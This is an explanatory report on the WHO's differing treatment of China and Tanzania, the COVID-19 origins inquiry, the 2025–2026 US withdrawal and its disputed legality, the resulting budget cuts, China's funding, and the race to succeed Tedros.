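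Such a public rebuke of a named country is very rare, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Concerns raised about possible Ebola cases in Tanzania*, which cites Al Jazeera. It could also have hurt Tanzania's economy, 17.5% of which came from travel and tourism, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Ebola situation escalates in Africa, WHO seeks Tanzania possible case details* (2019). The WHO reduced the potential damage by advising against any travel or trade restrictions.

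The rebuke does not seem to have worked quickly. Three days later, a WHO spokesperson said the agency still lacked the information it needed, according to UN News' *Tanzania urged to provide more information on suspected Ebola case*. The top civil servant in Tanzania's health ministry would still not name the illness when a reporter asked, according to The EastAfrican's *Tanzania fights Ebola case claims as WHO demands test results* (2019).

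The contrast with Tanzania is the best evidence that the WHO treated China more gently. The two outbreaks came four months apart, under the same Director-General, emergencies chief and treaty. Both governments answered the WHO's formal requests but left out the details it wanted. The WHO publicly criticized Tanzania eleven days after first hearing of the death in Dar es Salaam. Twelve days after first hearing of the pneumonia in Wuhan, it said it was "reassured" by China's investigations.

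The two cases differed in more than the power of the states involved. Ebola was already known to be deadly, and the WHO had declared an emergency over it in neighbouring Congo two months earlier. Tanzania was also refusing an outside test that could have settled whether the cases were Ebola, whereas China had just released the genome and sent some further information. The American health secretary publicly urged Tanzania to share laboratory results, and the head of the US disease control agency flew there, according to CIDRAP's *WHO pushes Tanzania on suspected Ebola cases*. The WHO therefore had its largest donor's support when it criticized Tanzania, while in January 2020 the American president was praising Xi.

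Power can also matter before the WHO says anything. In the recordings from January 2020, Ryan complained that China was not cooperating as some other countries had. "This would not happen in Congo and did not happen in Congo," he said, according to the Associated Press. He was probably thinking of the 2018 Ebola outbreak, when Congo depended heavily on foreign help. A government that depends on such help may find it harder to keep data from the WHO, and so give the WHO less reason to rebuke it. If so, counting public rebukes would understate the effect of power.

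### What the comparison can show

| Case | What the state withheld | What the WHO did in public | Leverage on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, SARS, 2003 | Access to Guangdong until April; most of Beijing's cases | Criticized China about eight weeks after hearing of the outbreak, then disputed its figures and warned travellers off | China controlled access; Brundtland was willing to use travel warnings and needed no votes |
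| West Africa, Ebola, 2014 | Nothing that led to a comparable public dispute | Declared an emergency after about four and a half months | The governments controlled access but needed foreign help |
| Tanzania, suspected Ebola, 2019 | Clinical data, test results and samples for outside testing | Issued a first notice after 2 days and a rebuke after 11 | Tanzania held the data but had a tourist industry to protect and the United States against it |
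| China, COVID-19, 2020 | The genome until 11–12 January; detailed patient data for longer | Praised China; declared an emergency after 30 days | China held nearly all the evidence; the WHO could offer approval or threaten publicity |

The four cases are enough to refute the claim that the WHO never criticizes a major power, and it was slowest of all with three poor countries. They can't show how much power matters on average, because the disease, the Director-General, the legal rules and the state's willingness to cooperate also varied, which leaves more plausible causes than cases. The published record is also skewed, because outsiders may never hear about the times the WHO pressed a government in private and got what it wanted.

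The best explanation is that the WHO is gentle with governments when it still hopes to get something from them. That hope was part of its reasoning in West Africa and probably most of it in Beijing. Powerful states benefit because they usually have more to offer and can refuse more easily, but weaker states benefit too. Tanzania fits less well, since the WHO still wanted its data when it rebuked the government.

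Researchers have studied the WHO's emergency decisions more systematically, though not to answer this question. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat et al., 2025) analyzed 101 statements issued between April 2009 and November 2023 by ten Emergency Committees, seven of which dealt with events that became PHEICs. One researcher coded the statements by hand without preset categories, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes. The team found that the committees had applied the criteria inconsistently and often did not explain how an outbreak met them. Statements since COVID-19 have been more detailed, including about the criteria.

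According to Hemmat et al., Mullen and colleagues also found, in an earlier analysis of 66 statements, that committees often failed to justify their decisions. Worsnop and colleagues found the travel and trade advice in the statements up to April 2023 hard to interpret and to relate to states' legal obligations.

Some of the inconsistencies involve weak states. During the Ebola outbreak of 2018–2020 in eastern Congo, the committee declined to recommend declaring an emergency at its first three meetings, even after acknowledging that cases in Uganda "constitute international spread of disease". At one point it called the outbreak extraordinary but said that formal recommendations would not improve the response. It changed its mind at the fourth meeting, after a case in the city of Goma. One of the reasons it gave, that the world was not paying enough attention, is not in the treaty.

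Powerful states do not consistently get slower declarations, either. Health authorities first identified swine flu in Mexico and the United States, yet the committee recommended declaring an emergency at its first meeting, in April 2009, even though it lacked important information. The United States had reported its cases promptly, which may have mattered more than its power. The MERS committee met repeatedly between 2013 and 2015 about outbreaks centred on Saudi Arabia and never recommended a declaration.

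The study is limited as evidence about deference because Hemmat et al. did not code how powerful the affected states were, and a committee that had given in to political pressure would be unlikely to say so in its official statement. The study does show that the committees interpret the criteria loosely enough for political considerations to affect the outcome without anyone breaking the rules.

A later decision by Tedros makes his caution in January 2020 look more like a choice. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease then spreading mainly in Europe and the Americas, although committee members opposed it nine to six. On 23 January 2020 half the committee favoured declaring an emergency, but he did not declare one. He may have been more careful with China, or he may have learned from the criticism in between.

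### Australia's call for an inquiry

The WHO's defenders say that confronting China would have been damaging. Australia's experience shows how damaging it could be for a government. On 19 April 2020 its foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the origins of the virus and the early response to it. A week later China's ambassador suggested in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef.

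In May 2020 China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley. Over the rest of the year it put heavy duties on wine and restricted or obstructed shipments of coal, cotton, timber and lobsters. It did not remove the barley duties until 2023 or the wine duties until 2024.

China gave other reasons for these measures, such as labelling violations and unfairly low prices, and its investigation of barley had begun in 2018. The two governments had also been quarrelling over Australia's ban on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and its laws against foreign interference. But the ambassador's warning makes the link to the inquiry hard to dismiss. The call for an inquiry was also on a list of 14 grievances that the Chinese embassy gave to Australian journalists that November.

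Australia's economy as a whole suffered less than the list of products suggests, because many exporters found other buyers and China kept buying Australian iron ore, which it needed. But the damage was severe for winemakers and lobster fishers who had relied on China.

The WHO sells nothing to China, so it didn't face this risk, but it did risk losing access. A Director-General who criticizes a powerful state also needs other governments' support, and after May 2020 any government considering giving it could see what had happened to Australia. The World Health Assembly did adopt a resolution that month asking the WHO to help find the source of the virus. China was able to support it partly because the text did not single China out.

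### From the joint study to the 2025 report

China had already kept the question of the virus's origins out of the Joint Mission of February 2020. According to the Associated Press, its foreign ministry set the terms of the visit and refused a visa to Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO's top animal-virus expert. Draft agendas show that planners dropped nearly every item about origins.

After the Assembly's resolution, the WHO had to negotiate with China again. They agreed the terms of a new study in July 2020, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The international experts did not start work in China until January 2021, more than a year after the outbreak began. Because this was a joint study and not an inspection, they shared responsibility for the report with Chinese colleagues and relied on Chinese institutions for most of the data.

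Liang Wannian, who had co-led the Joint Mission, again led the Chinese side. According to the Associated Press, he arranged for market workers to tell the visitors that nobody had sold live wildlife there, and for recent photographs of wildlife at the market to be cut from the report. In March 2021 the team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", although it had not had direct access to the evidence needed to judge. Tedros said publicly that it was "premature" to rule one out. China then wrote to the WHO that any future missions to investigate the origins should go to other countries.

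China did some of the follow-up work. The joint team had recommended testing stored blood from Wuhan, and Chinese scientists reported finding no antibodies to the virus in 43,850 samples taken from 32,484 donors before the outbreak. The result was useful, but the Chinese scientists did the testing themselves, and the WHO could not check the raw data.

In 2021 Tedros set up a new panel of 27 outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which had no power to inspect anything. In early 2023 Chinese researchers posted genetic data from swabs taken at the market three years earlier, then removed them. The data showed traces of the virus mixed with DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The WHO said that China should have shared the data years before, and its *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* asked for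 all such data to be made public.

SAGO published its main report on 27 June 2025, after 52 meetings. It concluded that the evidence favoured an animal origin but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident, because it had not received the information needed to assess one. Three sets of Chinese data were still outstanding:

- more than 500 genetic sequences of the virus from people infected early in the pandemic;
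- details of the animals on sale at Wuhan's markets, including where they came from and how Chinese teams had tested them;
- records of research, safety practices and staff health at laboratories in Wuhan.

The lack of data made both main theories harder to test. Without the second set, SAGO could not trace infected animals back to the farms that supplied the market, and without the third it could not assess an accident. Some of the missing data may never have existed. The panel said it knew more data existed, but acknowledged that evidence about a laboratory origin might not be available.

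WHO had also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports on the origins, and had not received everything it needed. But its press release named only China as failing to share what WHO had requested (WHO, 2025). Tedros appealed to "China and any other country" with relevant information. This public naming is close to the treatment Tanzania received, but it came more than five years after the first request, compared with 11 days for Tanzania.

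China's National Health Commission rejected part of the report. It said SAGO had found no new evidence and reached no conclusion contrary to the joint study, and it complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). The panel was also divided. Its Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be listed as authors, and a Brazilian member resigned two weeks before publication.

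The WHO became blunter as its chances of getting the data fell, as we would expect if its praise in 2020 was a bargaining tactic. By 2025 Tedros also had no election to worry about. But criticizing China achieved much less than it had in 2003. Beijing's official count of SARS cases rose more than ninefold within a week of Schnur's estimate. Four years after Tedros first challenged the joint study, China had still not handed over the early sequences.

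## Why did the United States stop paying the WHO and then leave?

China could withhold data from the WHO, but the United States, the WHO's largest donor, punished it for its conduct in 2020. President Trump stopped American payments in April 2020 and gave notice of withdrawal that July. Joe Biden cancelled the notice in January 2021, and Trump gave notice again four years later. The American government says its membership ended on 22 January 2026, but the WHO has not accepted this.

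### From thanks to a break

At first Trump praised China as warmly as Tedros did. On 24 January 2020, four days before Tedros met Xi in Beijing, Trump tweeted that the United States "greatly appreciates their efforts and transparency" and thanked Xi on behalf of the American people, according to NPR's *Fact-Checking And Assessing Trump's Letter Of Rebuke To WHO* (2020).

On 14 April, Trump suspended payments to the WHO while his administration investigated its response. On the night of 18 May, during the World Health Assembly, he tweeted a four-page letter to Tedros. In it, Trump (2020) threatened to make the freeze permanent and reconsider American membership unless the WHO committed to "major substantive improvements" within 30 days. The only improvement he specified was that the WHO show "independence from China". When NPR asked Ryan what changes the United States wanted, he suggested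 that they ask the US government.

On 29 May, 11 days after the letter and before its deadline, Trump announced that he was ending the relationship and accused the WHO of failing to hold Beijing to account, according to Quick News Africa's *US severs ties with WHO*. The UN spokesman Dujarric (2020) confirmed in *Note to Correspondents in answer to questions regarding the World Health Organization* that the United States gave formal notice on 6 July 2020, with the withdrawal to take effect a year later. Lawrence Gostin had told NPR in May that Congress would probably not approve a withdrawal. Congress never had to decide, because Biden retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, in a letter printed in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2021).

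The 30-day offer does not look like a serious attempt to get reforms. Trump did write that talks with Tedros had already begun, however, and they may have gone badly. Benjamin Mason Meier, a global health policy scholar at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that the United States was blaming the WHO for America's own "months and months" of inaction. Whether or not his accusations were true, Trump had an obvious reason to want someone to blame. About 100,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the end of May, he faced an election in November, and PolitiFact described China as a key target of his campaign.

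Trump signed Executive Order 14155 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, announcing that the United States would leave the WHO after all. The UN received the notice two days later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025), so the one-year notice period ended on 22 January 2026.

### The accusations of May 2020

Trump first accused the WHO of having "consistently ignored" credible warnings about Wuhan that dated from early December 2019 or before. He named *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, as one source, but it had published no such reports. Its editor, Richard Horton, replied the next day that its first papers on the outbreak, by Chinese scientists, appeared on 24 January 2020, according to the South China Morning Post. The journal called Trump's statement "factually incorrect", Axios reported in *Medical journal calls claim in Trump's letter to WHO "factually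 incorrect"* (2020). Health Policy Watch pointed out that one of those January papers dated the first patient's symptoms to 1 December. Trump's staff may have misread that paper.

He also repeated the charge that Taiwan had told the WHO of human-to-human transmission by 31 December, though Taiwan had already published its email, which does not mention such transmission. He misdescribed the WHO's tweet of 14 January too, writing that the WHO had "reaffirmed" a Chinese claim that the virus "could not be transmitted between humans". In the tweet, which he then quoted, the WHO said only that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of transmission. He left out Van Kerkhove's statement, on the same day, that limited transmission was possible.

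Several other accusations were largely true of China rather than the WHO. Chinese officials had reported late, ordered laboratories to destroy samples, silenced doctors and withheld data. Gostin thought China had been two to six weeks late in reporting, but he called such points "valid critiques of China but not the World Health Organization". Trump also credited China with informing the WHO of the cases on 31 December, when in fact the WHO found the Wuhan bulletin itself. He blamed the WHO for not investigating independently, which it could not do inside China without China's permission.

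Trump had a stronger case about the WHO's praise for China and its silences. Tedros commended China's transparency without mentioning that officials had punished doctors and stopped laboratories from publishing. According to the letter, the WHO also said nothing when the authorities closed Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory or when China kept the Joint Mission's two American members out of Wuhan. In March 2020 the WHO cited Chinese data to say that only 1% of reported cases had no symptoms, and its view that such cases mattered little turned out to be wrong. Gostin responded to the complaint about praise by saying that the United States had been "equally praising China at the time". That makes Trump an inconsistent critic, but it does not excuse the WHO, because other governments relied on the WHO, not on Trump, to assess the outbreak.

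Two of Trump's gravest charges went beyond the evidence. He wrote that Xi had "reportedly pressured" Tedros on 21 January not to declare an emergency, and that Tedros "gave in" the next day. *Der Spiegel* had reported the pressure, which the WHO denied, but Trump offered no evidence that Tedros gave in, and the even split in the Emergency Committee is enough to explain the decision. Trump also called the WHO's opposition to travel bans "deadly", arguing that it had led other governments to delay their own. Some governments probably lost time that way, but many others ignored the advice within days, and the WHO was applying a treaty that the United States had accepted.

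At the end of his letter, Trump held up Brundtland as a model. He was right that she had warned travellers away from southern China in 2003. He also credited her with condemning China for arresting whistle-blowers and censoring the media, but her remarks in New Delhi that April were much milder.

### The accusations of January 2026

On the day of the exit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Kennedy issued a joint statement, and their departments published a more detailed release, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (US Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2026).

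In the joint statement, Rubio and Kennedy accused the WHO of having "obstructed the timely and accurate sharing of critical information" and then concealed its failures. China, not the WHO, obstructed the sharing of information in January 2020, while WHO staff were trying to get it. The charge of concealment is stronger, since Tedros vouched for China's openness when his staff knew how much was missing, and the WHO's first timeline credited China with a report it had not made. But Rubio and Kennedy gave no examples, and no evidence for their claim that "nations hostile to American interests" drove the WHO's agenda.

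They also blamed "WHO-driven restrictions" for ruining small businesses. Governments, including American states and cities, imposed those restrictions. The WHO has no power to close businesses in any country.

The departments' release is more specific and mostly more accurate. The WHO did declare the emergency later than it could have, as the Independent Panel also found, but the delay was eight days, from 22 to 30 January, not the "critical weeks" the release claimed. The departments got weeks only by counting until the WHO used the word "pandemic". They were right that the WHO underestimated infection without symptoms and was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air. In March 2020 the WHO told the public flatly that COVID-19 was not airborne. That was a serious scientific mistake, but it is not evidence of deference to China.

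Their account of the search for the virus's origins is misleading. They complained that the WHO's report "rejected the possibility that scientists created the virus" although China had not supplied early genetic sequences or information about the Wuhan laboratories. The release does not mention that the WHO's expert panel had listed those gaps in its 2025 report and had declined to rule out a laboratory accident because of them.

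### The WHO's reply

The WHO replied on 24 January that it "stands by its response" (WHO, 2026). Tedros wrote on X that the reasons the US gave for withdrawing were "untrue" (Larson, 2026, *WHO chief says reasons US gave for withdrawing 'untrue'*).

Much of the reply is accurate. The WHO did ask China for information within a day of learning of the outbreak, and it had alerted other governments and begun to publish guidance by the time China reported its first death on 11 January. Fewer than 100 cases were known outside China when Tedros declared the emergency. The WHO also wrote that it had never recommended lockdowns, mask mandates or vaccine mandates. Tedros had commended the closure of Wuhan, and the Joint Mission had praised China's containment measures at length. This praise may have encouraged other governments to copy the measures, but it was not a recommendation that they do so.

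The WHO overstated its openness when it said it had "shared all information it had rapidly and transparently with the world". On 12 January it told the public that it was "reassured", within days of its staff complaining about missing data. Its public statements from those weeks also omitted the private warning about Wuhan's hospitals that one of its officials had received. The IHR's limits on sharing information supplied by governments would have prevented complete openness anyway.

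In its reply, the WHO also quoted Tedros selectively, including his warning that "this is not a drill" but not his remark of 3 February 2020 that the spread outside China could be "controlled easily". Its claim to serve all countries "without fear or favour" is hard to reconcile with its different treatment of Tanzania and China. The WHO conceded that "no organization or government got everything right" but did not name any mistake of its own.

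### Deference, reform and cost

In his executive order, Trump gave four reasons for leaving the WHO: its mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to adopt reforms, inappropriate political influence by member states, and "unfair funding practices". The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists them in its briefing *The World Health Organization (WHO)* (2025). The first and third are mostly the same complaint, that the WHO deferred to China, so there are three complaints to weigh.

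Good evidence supports the complaint that the WHO deferred to China in early 2020, but not the stronger claim that China controlled the organization. The complaint was becoming outdated by the time Trump acted on it again. Tedros had challenged China over the laboratory question in 2021, and in June 2025, halfway through the notice period for US withdrawal, the WHO publicly said China was withholding data.

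The departments claimed that the WHO "did not adopt meaningful reforms" after the pandemic. Member states amended the IHR in 2024 and adopted a new pandemic agreement in 2025, so the claim is true only if those changes were not meaningful. The departments also treated the WHO as separate from its members. Only governments can rewrite a treaty, not the secretariat, and the United States, then a member, rejected the amended IHR.

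The complaint about cost has little to do with COVID-19. According to the fact sheet that HHS published with the statements, the United States had recently paid about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. The Congressional Research Service's average for voluntary contributions is much lower, $237 million a year, but it covers a longer period, from 2012 to 2024. The yearly total ranged from $163 million to $816 million over a decade, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*.

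By the government's own figures, about 84% of the money (570 out of 681) was voluntary, and the United States could have stopped paying it without leaving. The dues are harder to call unfair, because the American share is 22% and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. A better argument for the American side is that the United States gets one vote out of 194, the same as a country that pays almost nothing. But members have had equal votes since 1948, and the WHO's conduct in 2020 did not change that.

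### Is the United States still a member?

The WHO Constitution has no exit clause. According to Think Global Health, an online magazine, its drafters declared in 1946 that a state could leave if it could not accept a later amendment, but they set out no general procedure for leaving.

In June 1948 Congress passed a joint resolution that authorized the president to accept membership in the WHO. It reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the organization's current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly accepted the United States on those terms, and no other member has such a right.

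The dispute is over whether the United States had to pay the WHO before leaving, not over the year's notice. Before the exit, the State Department told NPR (2026) that it would not pay because the WHO's failures had already cost Americans too much. The government then argued that the 1948 arrangement does not require payment at all, but NPR (2026) noted that this contradicts the text. Gostin called leaving without paying "unlawful". Brett Schaefer, of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, answered that a sovereign country is entitled to leave.

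Schaefer's argument is better than the government's because it does not depend on misreading the resolution. Its weakness is that the United States set this condition itself, and the other members admitted the country on that basis. The Congressional Research Service and Bosi's *Can the US Leave the WHO* both point out that the "current fiscal year" for which dues are owed could be 2025, when Trump gave notice, or 2026, when the withdrawal was to take effect. The United States has not paid the required dues under either reading.

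The Congressional Research Service considered it unclear whether American law allows a president to take the country out of the WHO without Congress. Gostin told Devex that he had tried to bring a lawsuit, but lawyers advised him that it was doubtful anyone had standing, meaning the right to sue. No court has ruled on whether the president has this power.

### How much is owed?

News reports of the debt differ by a factor of two, mostly because they count different things:

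- **About $130 million.** Stobbe and Shastri (2026), in *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO*, put the debt at "over $130 million". Just Security, a legal website, breaks a figure of $133 million down into $3 million left over from 2023 and $65 million for each of 2024 and 2025.
- **$260.6 million.** This is $130.3 million for each of the same two years, according to Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*.
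- **About $280 million.** NPR gave $278 million for 2024 and 2025 together, and reports from the Assembly in May 2026 used a figure of about $280 million, again for those two years.

The WHO bills its larger contributors half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, and $65 million is almost exactly half of $130.3 million, so the lowest figure probably leaves out the half owed in francs. The franc has also risen against the dollar, which may explain the increase from $260.6 million to $280 million. None of these totals includes dues for 2026, which the United States would also owe if it is still a member. As of February 2026, the United States separately owed $136.5 million to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which serves as the WHO's regional office for the Americas and which the United States has not left. That debt is easily confused with the lowest figure above.

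### What the Board and the Assembly decided

The Executive Board was supposed to advise the Assembly on the American exit when it met in February 2026, but it took no position. Israel was the only one of its 34 members to speak, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). Israel's ambassador said that the withdrawal had taken effect and there was nothing left to discuss. The representative of China, which was not then on the Board, expressed astonishment that the others chose to "remain silent".

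The Assembly dealt with the matter indirectly. On 21 May 2026 one of its two main committees agreed, by consensus and without debate, to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues for 2024 and 2025 were still unpaid. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reported that the United States was listed with nine developing countries, including Nigeria and Panama. EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reported that the full Assembly adopted the suspension.

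Losing its vote is no hardship for a government that says it has already left, but the decision matters because it implies that the United States is still a member. Gian Luca Burci, a former chief lawyer of the WHO, told Health Policy Watch that "for WHO the US is still a member until it pays". The Assembly did not say so outright, though, and on its website the WHO has described the American notice of withdrawal as "pending consideration". Official records elsewhere conflict. In early 2026 the UN, which keeps the treaty, still listed the United States as a party, while the Dutch Treaty Database's *Constitution of the World Health Organisation* gives its membership as terminated on 22 January 2026.

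The WHO has handled departures like this before, when seven Soviet-bloc states announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving. It refused to recognize the withdrawals and listed the states as "inactive". After Stalin's death they began to come back, and the WHO charged them only 5% of the dues they had missed, according to Think Global Health. On the same terms, a future American president could settle a debt of $280 million for $14 million. By staying vague, the member states have made it easy for the United States to return, but they have also shown other governments that leaving without paying has few consequences.

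### Argentina follows

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, an ally of Trump, announced in February 2025 that his country would leave too, because of "profound differences" with the WHO, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Argentina Says it Will Withdraw from WHO, Echoing Trump*. His government shared the American criticism of the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and objected to health advice that it considered political. It also presented the decision as a matter of sovereignty, although WHO advice doesn't bind anyone and Argentina could already decide its own health policies. When the year's notice ended on 17 March 2026, Foreign Minister Pablo Quirno said Argentina would keep its "capacity to make decisions regarding health policies", according to Grenada Chronicle's *Argentina officially withdraws from World Health Organization, following US*.

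Argentina has a weaker legal case than the United States, because it reserved no right to leave when it joined. Its notice, reproduced in WHO's *Collaboration within the United Nations system and with other intergovernmental organizations* (2025), relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for international agreements. Article 56 bars a state from leaving a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Argentina argues that sovereign states must be free to leave an international organization. In January 2026 Tedros advised the Board that the notice "should not be accepted as effective", citing the drafting history of the Constitution and the Soviet-bloc precedent. The American reservation supports his reading, because the United States would not have needed to bargain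 for a right that every member already had.

The Board passed on a proposal by Argentina and Israel to recognize Argentina's exit anyway. At the Assembly, Paraguay pressed for recognition and a group led by Norway opposed it. On 22 May the delegates agreed on a text that takes note of Argentina's letter and says that no "further action at this stage is desirable", according to Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*.

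Argentina has stayed in PAHO, through which it buys vaccines, and its ambassador told the Board that it would keep following the IHR. This arrangement caused some confusion early in 2026, when passengers on a cruise ship from an Argentinian port fell ill with hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. It was unclear whether Argentina had to notify the WHO or PAHO, and which of them was in charge.

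## What did the withdrawal do to the WHO's budget and to China's influence?

The United States had recently been paying the WHO about $681 million a year by its own figures, all but $111 million of it voluntary. Without that money, the WHO cut its planned budget by a fifth and expected to lose a quarter of its staff. China now owes the highest dues of any state and has a candidate for Director-General, but it appears from public records to have replaced little of the missing money.

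### The cuts

The Liberty Times (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, collected the main WHO figures from a South Korean newspaper and an internal WHO document obtained by Reuters. The table's last row, on the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), comes from Samantaroy (2026), *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security*.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WHO base budget, 2026–2027 | $5.3 billion (original plan) | $4.2 billion |
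| WHO staff | 9,401 (January 2025) | about 7,030 (June 2026) |
| Departments at WHO headquarters | 76 | 34 |
| Senior executives | 14 | 7 |
| Posts at PAHO | 1,042 (2024–2025) | about 869 (2026–2027) |

The budget cut is a little smaller than it looks. The WHO's base budget, which excludes emergency appeals, was about $5 billion for 2024–2025 and fell by about 15% in the next budget. The staff figure for June 2026 is probably a forecast, because Reuters obtained the document in November 2025, though the newspaper presents the loss of 2,371 people as a fact.

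It is hard to say how much of the cut is due to the American exit. Over a two-year budget, $681 million a year comes to about $1.36 billion, more than the whole $1.1 billion reduction. With the Congressional Research Service's lower average for voluntary contributions, $237 million a year, the two-year loss is about $700 million, or just under two thirds of the reduction. Both comparisons are rough, because some American money paid for emergency work outside the base budget. Health Policy Watch's *Want to Become the Next WHO Director-General?* reported a funding gap of $1 billion as of November 2025 and attributed it to the US withdrawal.

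Other donors were cutting back too. Germany planned further reductions in foreign aid after a 17% cut the year before, and it was doubtful whether the country would pay its full WHO pledge for 2026–2027, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Opens Nominations for Next Director General* (2026).

The United States has not left PAHO, but it has stopped paying its dues there as well, which are half of what PAHO's members owe. PAHO has cut its budget by 17% in response. For the 2027 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress to end the funding, calling PAHO and the WHO "corrupt organizations". Congress may still provide the money, and more than 100 former officials from both parties have asked it to.

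### What China pays

By August 2026, China's contributions to the WHO for 2025–2026 stood at $320 million, almost all of it dues, according to figures from the WHO's website reported by Sassmannshausen (2026) in *China Confirms Song Li's WHO Leadership Bid*. The United States says it had been paying more than twice that a year. China's contributions made it the fourth-largest funder, behind the Gates Foundation, the European Commission and the World Bank, which are not member states and so have no vote in the Assembly.

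China's voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). This limits its financial leverage, since dues are compulsory, but China could still pay them late. The Assembly is suspending the American vote only after two years of unpaid dues, so a large payer could withhold money from the WHO for a long time before facing any penalty. Sassmannshausen asked the WHO whether China had paid its 2026 dues in full and got no answer before publication. Across the UN, Chinese diplomats praise multilateralism while their government withholds contributions and supports budget cuts, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Words Without Money* (2026).

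On 20 May 2025 China's vice-premier, Liu Guozhong, told the World Health Assembly that China would give the WHO an additional $500 million over five years. Even if all of that were new money, it would come to $100 million a year, about 15% of what the United States says it used to pay. But China's mission in Geneva said the sum included increases in China's dues, voluntary contributions and projects paid for through a Chinese development fund. It did not say how much would come from each.

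Outsiders cannot tell how much China has paid. In a fundraising announcement on the day of Liu's speech, the WHO listed $80 million from Switzerland, $13.5 million from Sweden and $6 million from Qatar, but marked China's amount as still to be confirmed. Almost 17 months later, the Liberty Times could find no public record of payments towards the pledge. The newspaper asked in its headline whether China had paid anything at all, which goes further than the evidence. The pledge counts China's higher dues, so China can fulfil part of it by paying those dues, and the pledge is therefore worth less than it sounds.

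### The race to succeed Tedros

On 8 October 2026 China's foreign ministry confirmed that it had nominated Song Li, a senior health official, to be the next Director-General. China had at first kept the nomination confidential, as WHO rules allow governments to do until the last of the year's regional meetings. Two days before the announcement, diplomats were still giving conflicting accounts of who the candidate was, according to *China Has Nominated Candidate For WHO Director General Whose Name Remains Undisclosed* (Fletcher, 2026).

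Song trained as an obstetrician and has spent two decades at the National Health Commission, where she has led the department for women's and children's health since 2021. Health Policy Watch's *Candidate Song* (2026) reports that she also belongs to the secretariat of the All-China Women's Federation, which the Communist Party leads, and that she lost a 2023 election to run the WHO's Western Pacific region. In January 2020, the Commission ordered Chinese laboratories not to publish on the virus. Song's official biography credits her with an active role in the response to COVID-19, but the only 2020 work mentioned in Gulf Times' *China has nominated health official Song Li as WHO head* (2026) is guidance on the care of mothers and children.

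Her six rivals include Hans Kluge (nominated by Belgium), who runs the WHO's European region, and Hanan Balkhy (nominated by Saudi Arabia), who runs its Eastern Mediterranean region. The others are María Neira (Spain), Hanan Al-Kuwari (Qatar), Budi Gunadi Sadikin (Indonesia) and Gevorg Tamamyan, an oncologist nominated by Botswana.

All seven appeared before member states in Geneva on 18 and 19 November. According to a Chinese state television report (2026), Song promised a more efficient and accountable WHO and said it must put the amended IHR and the pandemic agreement into practice. In the remarks the broadcaster quoted, she did not mention the data from Wuhan that the WHO is still requesting.

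A Chinese official might not be able to act independently of Beijing. Mukesh Kapila, a global health veteran, raised this concern during her 2023 campaign, noting that China sometimes summons home nationals in international posts who displease it. The best-known case is Meng Hongwei, the president of Interpol, whom the Chinese authorities detained on a visit home in 2018. The WHO Constitution forbids a Director-General to take instructions from any government, but it cannot protect a Director-General from arrest by their own government. However, China also nominated Margaret Chan, who led the WHO from 2007 to 2017, and the best-documented complaint about her, the slow response to Ebola, had nothing to do with China.

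The health-law scholar Lawrence Gostin doubts that Song can win. He told Sassmannshausen that he saw no "global appetite" for a Director-General from China after the pandemic. This is one expert's guess about a secret ballot, but the 2023 defeat is consistent with it.

China could also benefit even if its candidate loses. A former senior WHO official told Reuters, in the story Gulf Times carried, that Beijing may use the candidacy as leverage to get more Chinese officials into senior posts. The WHO has only seven top executives left, so each of those posts matters more than before.

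As of early December 2026, nobody has voted in the election for the next WHO Director-General. According to *WHO Director-General elections* (2026) by KEI, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, the Executive Board will meet from 25 January to 2 February 2027 to shortlist up to five candidates and then nominate up to three. China, Spain and Saudi Arabia each have a candidate and a seat on the Board, while the United States has neither. The Assembly will choose the Director-General in May, at the same meeting where the suspension of the American vote is due to begin.

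### Does leaving work as a punishment?

People who support the exit argue that only financial pressure can discipline an international agency. In their view, a Director-General can survive bad reviews from expert panels, whose recommendations are not binding, but has to respond to losing a fifth of the budget. They also argue that when a government complains for years and keeps paying, the agency's leaders learn that they can ignore complaints.

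Critics answer that by leaving, the United States gives up votes, posts and information, and that China, whose influence it complained about, is the country most likely to gain them. A senior European policymaker told Fletcher that China saw an opening in the "power void" left by the American departure. Andrew Natsios, a Republican who ran humanitarian programmes under several presidents, told Samantaroy that it was "delusional to think we can stop disease at our borders". He was defending PAHO, but the argument applies equally to the WHO.

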